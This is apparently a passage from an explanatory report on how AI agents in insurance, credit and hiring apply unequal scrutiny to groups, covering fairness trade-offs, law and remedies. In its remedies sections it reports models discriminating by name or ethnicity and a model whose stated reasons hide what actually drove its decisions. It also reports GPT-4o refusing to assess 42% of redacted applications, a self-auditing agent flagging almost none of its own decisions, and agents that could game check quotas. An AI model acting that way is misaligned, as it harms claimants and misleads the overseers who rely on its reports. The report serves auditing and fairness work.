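An insurer could defend itself with Gardiner's distinction. People check when they haven't made up their minds, so an agent that asks for a receipt has not concluded that the claimant is a fraud. But this doesn't fully answer the complaint that the insurer takes one group's word and makes the other earn its trust by providing proof. The complaint holds whether or not a language model has beliefs, since the claimant gets the same letter either way.

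### Four standards in conflict

Suppose the insurer accepts the risk estimates and wants to divide its 300 checks fairly. It will check all 120 high-risk claims, which leaves 180 checks for the medium-risk ones. Four standards of fairness each imply a different division. The last row of the table adds a lottery that gives every medium-risk claim the same chance of a check, regardless of group. Each cell lists the figure for A first, then B.

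| Rule | Checks | Hit rate | Honest people checked | Frauds caught | Chance of a check for a medium-risk claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal check rates | 150, 150 | 29%, 47% | 5.5%, 4.3% | 63%, 44% | 31%, 7% |
| Equal hit rates | 100, 200 | 38%, 38% | 3.2%, 6.7% | 56%, 48% | 17%, 13% |
| Equal burden on honest people | 137, 163 | 30%, 44% | 4.9%, 4.9% | 61%, 45% | 27%, 9% |
| Equal detection of fraud | 60, 240 | 57%, 33% | 1.3%, 8.7% | 50%, 50% | 6%, 17% |
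| Lottery that ignores group | 89, 211 | 41%, 37% | 2.7%, 7.3% | 54%, 48% | 14%, 14% |

Efficiency gives no reason to prefer one rule here. Every rule finds 114 frauds and checks 186 honest people in total, because a check on a medium-risk claim has a 10% chance of finding fraud in either group. The rules differ only in how many honest people are checked and how many frauds are missed in each group.

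Equal check rates should appeal to people who distrust the insurer's estimates, because verifying compliance doesn't require knowing the true fraud rates. The drawback is that a medium-risk claimant in A is about four times as likely to be checked as one in B.

An insurer might prefer equal hit rates, which make its checks equally productive in both groups. But because of infra-marginality, the insurer would still have to treat medium-risk claims from A and B slightly differently to achieve them.

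Honest claimants and their advocates have the most reason to want an equal burden. Amsterdam chose a version of this standard for Smart Check, its welfare model. In this example, the standard gives nearly the same result as equal check rates because most claimants are honest. The two results would differ more if fraud were more common.

Equal detection is a suitable standard when checks protect the people being checked. If the checks were scans for tumours, a hospital that found 63% of tumours in one group and 44% in another would have a serious problem. In fraud checks, the same standard is harsh on honest people in B, who are more than six times as likely to be checked as honest people in A.

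The lottery meets none of the four standards, yet it is the only rule in the table that treats equally risky claims alike, as the definition of equal scrutiny requires. If A and B had the same mix of risks, the lottery would meet all four. Better software can't remove this conflict, which comes from the difference in risk between A and B. Mathematicians have proved similar results for tests of final decisions, and Morla and colleagues acknowledge that those results still apply when tests measure what agents do instead of what they write.

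For fraud checks, the lottery seems the easiest rule to defend to an individual claimant, because the insurer can say that anyone with the same claim would have had the same chance of being checked. But the lottery depends entirely on the risk estimates. An insurer that can't show that a medium-risk claim from B is as risky as one from A has a good reason to limit the gap in burden between A and B as well.

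### Groups that need a closer look

A check can also help the person being checked. In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose that a system collect more information about people who are harder to classify, so that its decisions are about equally accurate for everyone.

Their system has a limited budget for information. If $b_i$ is the number of facts it collects about person $i$, the average over $n$ people must stay within a fixed limit:

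$$\bar{b} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i < b_{\max}.$$

A system with a limited budget for checking documents can check more for some people than for others. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claimants in group A, whose records are good, and 1,000 in group B, many of whom arrived in the country recently. Each document independently points to the right decision 90% of the time for A and 75% of the time for B, and the insurer follows the majority. It can check an average of three documents per person.

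| Policy | Wrong decisions in A | Wrong decisions in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three documents each | 28 | 156 | 184 |
| Three documents each, with random errors added in A | 156 | 156 | 312 |
| One document for A, five for B | 100 | 104 | 204 |

Equal effort leaves B with more than five times as many wrong decisions as A. Some earlier methods for equalising error rates worked like the second policy, by randomising decisions about the group that the system predicted better. Moving documents from A to B almost closes the gap with far fewer mistakes than the second policy. In tests on four real datasets, Noriega-Campero and colleagues found that their approach could produce substantially fewer errors of both kinds than randomised methods.

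In the example, unequal effort also raises total errors from 184 to 204, because documents about A are more informative. If claimants have to supply the documents themselves, people in B must do five times as much work as people in A to get decisions of the same quality. An agent that looked up the extra facts in other databases would spare them this work, but they would still lose privacy.

The reason for the extra effort matters too. An agent that asks for another document because a lookup returned nothing is responding to a relevant fact, and should ask the same of anyone whose lookup fails. If it asks because the claimant has a foreign name, it is using the name to guess how good the records are. Noriega-Campero and colleagues allow a system to divide its budget by group or by individual, but only division by individual is likely to be legal for a lender in the United States.

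### Document requests under US credit law

US credit law comes closest to naming unequal scrutiny directly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, which federal regulations (eCFR) define to include "information requirements" and "investigation procedures". A lender can therefore break the law by discriminating in what it asks applicants or how it investigates them, even before it makes a credit decision.

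The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the main regulator of consumer lending. The official commentary in its *§ 1002.4 General rules* gives examples of disparate treatment, which means treating similar applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. In one, a lender requires more documentation from a minority applicant than from a similar non-minority applicant. The example doesn't mention anyone being refused a loan.

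Such treatment is illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate", according to the same commentary. That wording seems to cover a language model that responds to names without being told to. A lender can defend itself with a legitimate reason, such as a mismatched address, unless that reason is a pretext. A matched-pair test could help expose a pretext by showing that the agent ignored the same mismatch under another name.

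The version of the commentary that the CFPB adopted in 2026 states that credit scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively, but that disparate treatment could occur where a lender combines scoring with individual discretion. An agent that chooses its own checks arguably has that kind of discretion, but the commentary doesn't discuss AI agents, so applying it to them is an inference.

### The 2026 change to disparate-impact rules

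A neutral rule can still affect one group more than others. Suppose an agent asks every applicant with a new bank account for extra documents, and most of those applicants are immigrants. A challenge to this rule would be a disparate-impact claim, which concerns unequal effects and does not require that the agent treat similar people differently.

CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April, removed such claims from the credit regulation, which had recognised them since 1977. The regulation now forbids a neutral criterion only if someone designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to help or hurt people on that basis.

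The CFPB argues mainly from the text of the credit law. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, and the CFPB finds no such language in this one. It also worries that fear of these claims will lead lenders to consider race when they design their policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments came from individuals, and a majority opposed the change. Many opponents argued that disparate-impact claims matter more as lenders adopt AI, because complex systems can discriminate even when no one intends it.

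The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Four organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, had sued in May to overturn it, but Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they didn't ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. The two sides are due to finish their written arguments on 12 January 2027. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that, before the rule took effect, the regulator had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. An agent's unintended response to names may still be illegal, but the main regulator is now less likely to look for it.

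### US housing and employment law

Housing law still allows disparate-impact claims, which the Supreme Court recognised under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. The homeowners suing State Farm rely on that act. Judge Virginia Kendall let part of their case go ahead in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023). The homeowners' survey found that State Farm had settled 30% of Black policyholders' claims within a month, compared with 39% of white policyholders' claims, in addition to the gap in paperwork described earlier.

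Kendall looked for a statistical disparity, a specific policy, and a causal link between them. She accepted that State Farm's decision to automate claims processing with algorithms was such a policy. State Farm objected that the survey might not have controlled for factors other than race, but she held that the homeowners didn't need to prove the disparity conclusively at this stage. She had to assume their allegations were true, so she did not find that State Farm discriminated.

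The ruling matters because the surviving claim is about delay and paperwork as well as money. Kendall treated home insurance as a service connected with buying a home, which brought it under one section of the act. She dismissed claims under two other sections, one of which applies only when discrimination makes a home unavailable. According to Haska and Younas, the court later limited the first phase of evidence-gathering to the algorithms that separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from simple ones.

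Insurers have also argued that the Fair Housing Act shouldn't apply to decisions based on risk. In 2013, the US housing department refused to exempt such decisions from its disparate-impact rule, and an insurers' association sued. *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (Pallmeyer, 2024) denied the association's request for judgment in its favour. But an executive order of April 2025 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the Justice Department's opinion on the hiring guidelines, described earlier, follows that policy.

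Under employment law, a worker who alleges disparate treatment has to show some harm to the terms of the job. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a case about a police sergeant's transfer, the Supreme Court held that the harm needn't be significant. The ruling might make it easier for an employee to challenge an extra background check, although the court didn't consider one.

### Stereotypes and extra questions in UK and EU law

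A British case shows why an accurate stereotype may be no defence. In 2001 UK immigration officers began interviewing passengers at Prague Airport to stop people from flying to Britain to claim asylum. Most Czech asylum seekers were Roma. An observer who watched flights over four months in 2002 counted 68 refusals among 78 Roma passengers and 14 among 6,170 others. Officers took 80% of the Roma to a second interview area, compared with less than 1% of the others.

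Campaigners also sent test passengers. Officers let a non-Roma woman through after five minutes of questions. They also let a Roma journalist through, but only after what seemed to her like half an hour of questions and a wait in a separate room. An audit that counted only refusals would have recorded the same result for both women.

In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that the arrangements were "inherently and systematically discriminatory", as European Sources Online's *Screening of Roma in Prague ruled unlawful* (2004) reports. A lower court had reasoned that the officers were sceptical of Roma passengers because they were likely to seek asylum, not because they were Roma. Baroness Hale, one of the judges, rejected this, reasoning that the officers knew whom to doubt only because those passengers were Roma, and that the law requires officials to treat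 each person as an individual even if a generalisation about the group is true.

The case involved refusals as well as questioning, so it doesn't settle whether longer questioning alone would have been unlawful. But ministers had earlier authorised officers to subject Roma and some other groups to "a more rigorous examination" at the border, as an exception to the ban on race discrimination. They would hardly have needed the exception if a tougher examination weren't discrimination. The officers in Prague also kept no record of passengers' ethnicity, so the government had no figures of its own to counter the observer's.

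The Equality Act 2010 has since replaced the law in that case, but it keeps the main distinction. A good purpose does not justify direct race discrimination, but a neutral rule that disadvantages one group is lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. So a UK insurer could defend extra checks on new accounts with evidence that they work, but could not defend extra checks on Roma names that way.

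EU law draws a similar line. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), an electricity company suspected tampering in a mostly Roma district, so it hung the meters there six or seven metres up, out of customers' reach. Elsewhere the meters were below two metres. The EU's Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it had. It also noted that the practice was offensive and stigmatising. The suspicion fell on everyone in the district, including the customer who complained, who wasn't Roma.

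### The Dutch SyRI judgment

A flag can have legal consequences even if no investigation follows. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. It found that a risk report significantly affected the person it concerned, even though the report was not a decision about their benefits.

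The court objected mainly to secrecy. The government didn't disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, so people couldn't defend themselves against a report and the court couldn't check how the system worked. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that it would discriminate against poorer people and immigrants. The court didn't find that this had happened, but better records might have made it possible to tell.

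### Logs and bias under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some of those records. Providers must design high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and both providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must address the risk that biased outputs become future inputs, as in the feedback loop described earlier.

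Whether these duties apply depends on what the agent does. The act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. It covers life and health insurance but not home insurance, so it probably doesn't include the agent that checks roof claims. The creditworthiness entry also exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Some of the agents most likely to investigate people may therefore not be subject to the strictest rules.

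The act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed here, so the original date may no longer hold. The act doesn't require anyone to compare the number of checks across groups. An operator could make that comparison with a log kept for six months, but a rare kind of check might take longer to produce enough cases.

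## What reduces unequal scrutiny?

Hiding group cues from an AI agent works better than telling it to ignore them, although other details in a file often reveal the group anyway. Rules about how many checks each case gets can limit the effect of any remaining bias. Most of the evidence comes from hiring experiments that measured final decisions, so applying it to an agent's checks is an inference. One exception is Toles and colleagues' test of a confidence filter on bank statements. The filter narrowed the average gap in flags between English and non-English names but widened it for some models.

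### Telling the agent not to discriminate

An instruction is the easiest remedy to apply, and it can be used with any model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. Models read résumés that differed only in the race or gender suggested by the name, and decided whether to offer an interview. The instructions seemed to work in a bare version of the test, where four open models offered interviews to Black and white applicants at rates that differed by at most about 2 percentage points.

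The researchers then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With text from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants, although the instructions were the same. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering, but returned when the employer wanted only the top 10% of candidates. Removing Meta's language about diversity, an obvious possible cause, left gaps of similar size.

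An insurer's agent works from long instructions and a full claim file, which is closer to the realistic test than to the bare one. Morla and colleagues, whose own test profiles were short, cite the result as a warning that a measured bias depends on the context supplied.

Instructions have also failed with a newer set of models. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 60 Japanese-format résumés from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher than those with men's. Telling the models to ignore name and gender reduced the gap to 0.14, a change that could easily be chance. The researchers tried only one wording, but *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found two prompt-based remedies ineffective. Neither study repeated the comparison between bare and realistic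 settings.

Bias can change from one model to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, found that OpenAI's models favoured white applicants by 2.1 points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.6 points in 2024, and showed no racial gap in 2026. An instruction written to counter one model's bias may not help its successor, or may make it more biased.

Instructions can also improve group averages while making individual answers worse. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two older models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the model's answer when the text omitted race and gender. Their measure of an answer is

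$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})},$$

and the table shows how far GPT-4.1's answers were, on average, from its answers without that information.

| Instruction | Average distance from the blind answer |
|---|---|
| None | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, after seeing the original | 7.25 |

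A distance of 3.85 is enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 98%. Every instruction increased the distance, even though the instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups. An audit that compared only group averages would have shown an improvement.

### Hiding the name until the evidence is in

Hiding names would equalise attention in the landlord model described earlier, because a closer look would have the same value for every applicant. If the two groups apply in equal numbers, that value is the average of 0.198 and 0.083, or about 0.14. This is more than the 0.1 that a look costs, so the landlord examines everyone, and the gap in acceptance rates falls from 31 points to 15. If a look cost 0.15, however, the landlord would go from examining one group to examining nobody.

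Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gender gap in the Japanese experiment. Hoffstedde and colleagues used software that replaced each name with a placeholder. But this result was almost guaranteed, because the résumés in each pair were identical apart from the name. The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the redacted applications. A claims agent that refused redacted claims would delay the people the redaction was meant to protect.

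Real files contain many other clues. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 4,100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. Most listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of one of four ethnic groups and one gender. The models they tested scored at least 0.92 at identifying ethnicity and 0.91 at identifying gender, where 1 is perfect. Languages revealed ethnicity, while activities and hobbies revealed gender. Without any of the four kinds of detail, Gemini 3 Flash's score for ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13.

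The 18 models in the study also tended to rank résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers above those with Malay and Indian ones, even though the qualifications were the same. Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical markers, so real résumés may give weaker signals. Some markers, such as a robotics club, could also be relevant to a job. But when the only difference was a language the job didn't require, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested.

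An insurer can't delete every such clue, because the agent needs an address to confirm a storm and has to know which language to write in. Other clues are easy to overlook, such as a claimant's writing style, which would remain after their name was removed. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to generate factors that might affect decisions, and their tests found that Spanish fluency and formal writing had effects that didn't appear in the stated reasons.

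Hiding authors' names conceals their identity better when reviewers don't usually work with them. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, by Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, reports that 300 Google engineers reviewed 5,217 changes in 2019 without seeing the authors' names. They correctly guessed the author in 76.6% of normal reviews, which are mostly of teammates' work, but in only 4.6% of coding style reviews, for which Google assigns reviewers at random. The experiment did not test whether hiding names reduced bias. An AI agent is more like the randomly assigned reviewer, since it usually has no history with the claimant, but it can guess a person's group without identifying them.

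Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend revealing the author directly after the review, with an option to do so earlier when necessary. An insurer could adapt this by having its software look up the policy and past claims, then pass the results to the agent without the claimant's name. The agent would examine the storm, the damage and the repair bill and record a provisional conclusion. It would receive the name only after that, for checks that need one, such as confirming who owns the house. If it then asked for more photographs of the roof, the log would show that the request came after the name was revealed.

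A variation is to let the agent consult a copy of itself that has never seen the name. Christian and Mazor gave two models a tool for this. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer to a correctly redacted prompt, both models mostly adopted it, and neither showed a significant bias for or against any group. The models were less reliable when they had to use the tool themselves. Told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted its copy only 24% of the time, and it left gendered pronouns in a third of its requests to the copy. An insurer would do better to have its software redact the file and consult the copy every time.

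This takes extra computation and time, but it gives the insurer a record of the copy's input, its recommendation and whether the agent followed it. If the agent repeatedly added checks that the copy hadn't recommended, mostly for one group, that would be strong evidence of unequal scrutiny.

### Editing the model's internal representation

When clues to a person's group have to stay in the file, a developer can instead try to stop the model from using them. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction $u$ that corresponds to race. They then replaced every activation $v$ with

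$$v' = v - (\langle v, u \rangle - b)\,u,$$

where $\langle v, u \rangle$ is the position of $v$ along that direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups' average positions are 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4, and the edit moves every text to 4. The researchers did the same for gender.

The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every realistic setting, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership of a college's alumni network. Without the edit, models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges such as Howard over those linked to Georgetown or Emory, a bias that removing names would not have prevented.

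The edit only slightly reduced most of the models' general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of them and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. A bigger limitation is that the edit requires access to a model's internal workings, which an insurer doesn't have if it rents a commercial model over the internet.

An edit also covers only the groups the developer thought of. Karvonen and Marks edited for race (Black or white) and gender (male or female). *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that models favour female and Black candidates but penalise disabled ones, and edits for race and gender were not designed to remove the bias against disabled candidates. Karvonen and Marks also did not test an agent that takes many steps.

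### Minimum and random checks

An insurer can also require the agent to complete a fixed minimum set of checks on every claim, whatever it expects to find. The best evidence that this helps comes from research on people. Coffman and colleagues, discussed earlier, found that evaluators made fewer mistakes when they had to look at every clue.

Requiring a minimum number of checks per claim protects people from too little scrutiny but not from too much. Suppose an agent averages one check per claim for group A and three for group B, with 1,000 claims from each, for a total of 4,000 checks. If the insurer requires at least two checks on every claim and B's average stays at three, the total rises to 5,000 and B still gets 50% more checks than A. If the total must stay at 4,000, every claim gets exactly two, leaving no extra checks for claims that look suspicious.

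The extra checks also burden honest people. If each check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, going from one check to two falsely flags about 48 more of every 1,000 honest claimants in A. The insurer should also specify which checks count, since an agent could reach a minimum number by repeating a trivial lookup.

An agent can make some of its checks random and still find almost as many problems. In the earlier example of checking by risk, the insurer found 114 frauds with 300 checks, 180 of them on medium-risk claims. Suppose it moves 30 of those 180 checks to claims picked at random from the ones it would otherwise leave unchecked. It would miss about 3 of the frauds it found before and find about 1 new one, for a total of 112. It would also get data that don't depend on the agent's suspicions. Wu and colleagues found that rewarding exploration reduced bias in their hiring game, but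 their bonus depended on each person's group, whereas random selection doesn't require that information.

### A reason for every extra check

An insurer could require the agent to give a reason specific to the claim before checking it beyond the minimum. An invoice dated the day before the storm would be such a reason, but "further verification needed" would be too vague.

Requiring a model to explain its decisions doesn't reliably make them fairer. Tan and colleagues asked models for two or three sentences of explanation before each verdict. The average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, from 0.065 to 0.072 when models compared two résumés and from 0.063 to 0.072 when they scored each one separately, although the gap shrank for some models. The reason a model gives may also not be the real one. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's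 decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never acknowledged either.

A specific reason is still useful because a reviewer can test it without knowing the agent's motives. The reviewer can confirm that an invoice has the wrong date, then find every other claim with a misdated invoice. Suppose there are 40 such claims from each group, and the agent asked for a corrected invoice in 10 from A and 30 from B. The agent's reason was true every time, but the agent applied it three times as often to B, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

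This requires the software to search all the claims for the problem, since the agent writes nothing about mismatches it lets pass. Reviewers also have to spend time reading the reasons, and an agent that must always give a reason may learn to pick out trivial discrepancies.

### A second agent as auditor

An insurer with too many claims for human reviewers might have one AI agent review another's decisions. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) tested this arrangement in a simulated disaster where patients competed for a few hospital beds. Each patient had a twin with the same medical details who differed in one respect, such as nationality, religion, body type or brand of phone. Arslan counted a pair as biased if the twins received different outcomes.

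All the agents ran on one older model, GPT-4o-mini. In half of the 192 runs, a single agent assessed patients, allocated beds and audited its own decisions. In the other half, four agents assessed patients, three allocated beds and two audited the decisions. Arslan also varied how quickly patients arrived, how many beds there were and how many decisions the auditors could review in each round.

Across the simulation's 2,304 matched pairs, dividing the work had no clear effect on how often twins were treated differently, which happened in 79 of 1,152 pairs with one agent (6.9%) and 70 of 1,152 with nine (6.1%). But a single agent auditing itself flagged well under 1% of its own decisions, while separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on which of five rules they applied. More flags don't necessarily mean better audits, since an auditor that flagged everything would also catch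 every biased decision.

Even with separate auditors, 30.0% of the biased outcomes went unnoticed by any agent. Most of these came from runs in which the auditors could review only one decision per round. Arslan then repeated those runs with a different queue that put the riskiest decisions first. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | No limit on reviews | One review per round, first come first served | One review per round, riskiest first |
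|---|---|---|---|
| Biased pairs | 38 | 32 | 24 |
| Reviewed | 38 (100%) | 21 (65.6%) | 22 (91.7%) |
| Noticed | 31 (81.6%) | 18 (56.2%) | 19 (79.2%) |
| Never noticed | 7 (18.4%) | 14 (43.8%) | 5 (20.8%) |

The overloaded auditors missed more bias because they reviewed fewer cases. When they reviewed a biased pair, they noticed the bias 86% of the time, compared with 82% when they had no limit. The new queue restored most of the lost coverage without extra reviews.

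These samples are small. The 86% is 18 pairs out of 21, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 95%, and the auditors' judgement may have got somewhat worse under pressure. The improvement in coverage from the new queue is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the improvement in bias noticed is not (p = 0.092). The study also didn't measure how much results vary by chance, which may explain some of the biased pairs.

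The queue also directs scrutiny, because it gave priority to decisions that denied a patient a bed or whose stated reason mentioned a protected characteristic. This suits a hospital, where a review can help someone who was wrongly refused. But it means favouritism is reviewed last, because an agent that is too generous to one group issues no denials to that group. The second criterion would rarely have applied to the hiring models above, which never mentioned race or gender in their reasons.

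If an insurance company's queue put suspected fraud first and the first agent wrongly flagged more people in one group, the auditor would spend more time on that group too, and each review could delay a payment. The insurer could reserve some reviews for a random sample of decisions, including approvals, to find out what its queue misses.

### What a claims agent's log must contain

None of these remedies can be evaluated without a record of what the agent did. Here is what a log might contain for one roof claim:

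| Day | Step | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim arrives | Versions of the model, instructions and tools; facts on the form; name hidden |
| 1 | Weather lookup | Date and place searched; hail confirmed |
| 1 | Search of past claims | Ten years searched; nothing found |
| 1 | Flag on the invoice | Reason: dated the day before the storm |
| 1 | Photograph analysis skipped | Reason: damage clear from the roofer's report |
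| 1 | Message to claimant | Request for a corrected invoice |
| 6 | Reply | Corrected invoice received after five days |
| 6 | Name revealed | Ownership confirmed; no further requests |
| 6 | Agent stops | Reason: evidence sufficient |
| 6 | Payment | Paid in full |

The full log includes one request and a five-day wait. Unlike a simple list of tool calls, it also records how many years of past claims the agent searched and an available check that it skipped. The version numbers matter because a change to the instructions could create a gap that a full-year average would hide.

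The insurer should also log a few facts that the agent doesn't control. If the insurer selected the claim for a random check, the log should include the probability of selection so that the auditor can weight the result correctly. If a human or another agent reviewed the claim, the log should show the claim's place in the queue. Abandoned claims should stay in the log with their last request.

The agent itself shouldn't be able to read old logs, or the flag on this invoice could feed the loop described earlier.

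#### Group data and privacy

The log above doesn't record which group the claimant belongs to, and a process audit of real claims can't compare groups without that. An insurer could ask claimants, but some would decline, and others might reasonably worry about how the company would use the answer. It could instead estimate race from names and addresses, as researchers did for US tax audits, but errors in those estimates tend to make disparities look smaller. Suppose an agent checks 10% of group A's claims and 30% of group B's, the groups are the same size, and the estimate is wrong for a random fifth of each. The auditor would see rates of 14% and 26%, a gap of 12 points instead of the true 20.

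Either method creates a sensitive list that someone could steal or misuse. The insurer can reduce the risk by keeping group data in a separate database that neither the agent nor the claims staff can open. An auditor would link it to the logs by claim number and report only totals. Arslan included two rules in the triage simulation that can conflict here. Agents should pass on only the demographic detail the next agent needs, but the record should let somebody reconstruct every decision. Storing group data separately is one way to satisfy both rules.

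Keeping data for longer makes audits more informative, but it also increases the damage a leak would do. An insurer that receives 1,000 claims a year from each group would need about eight months of logs to tell a 10% flag rate from a 15% one. For a group that files 100 claims a year, it would need almost seven years of logs, so the smallest groups would have to give up the most privacy to get the same protection.

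A matched-pair test avoids this problem because the claimants are invented. An insurer could run one before launch and after each change to the model or its instructions. But invented claimants don't give up, so the insurer would need records of real claims to find out which people do when an agent keeps asking for documents.
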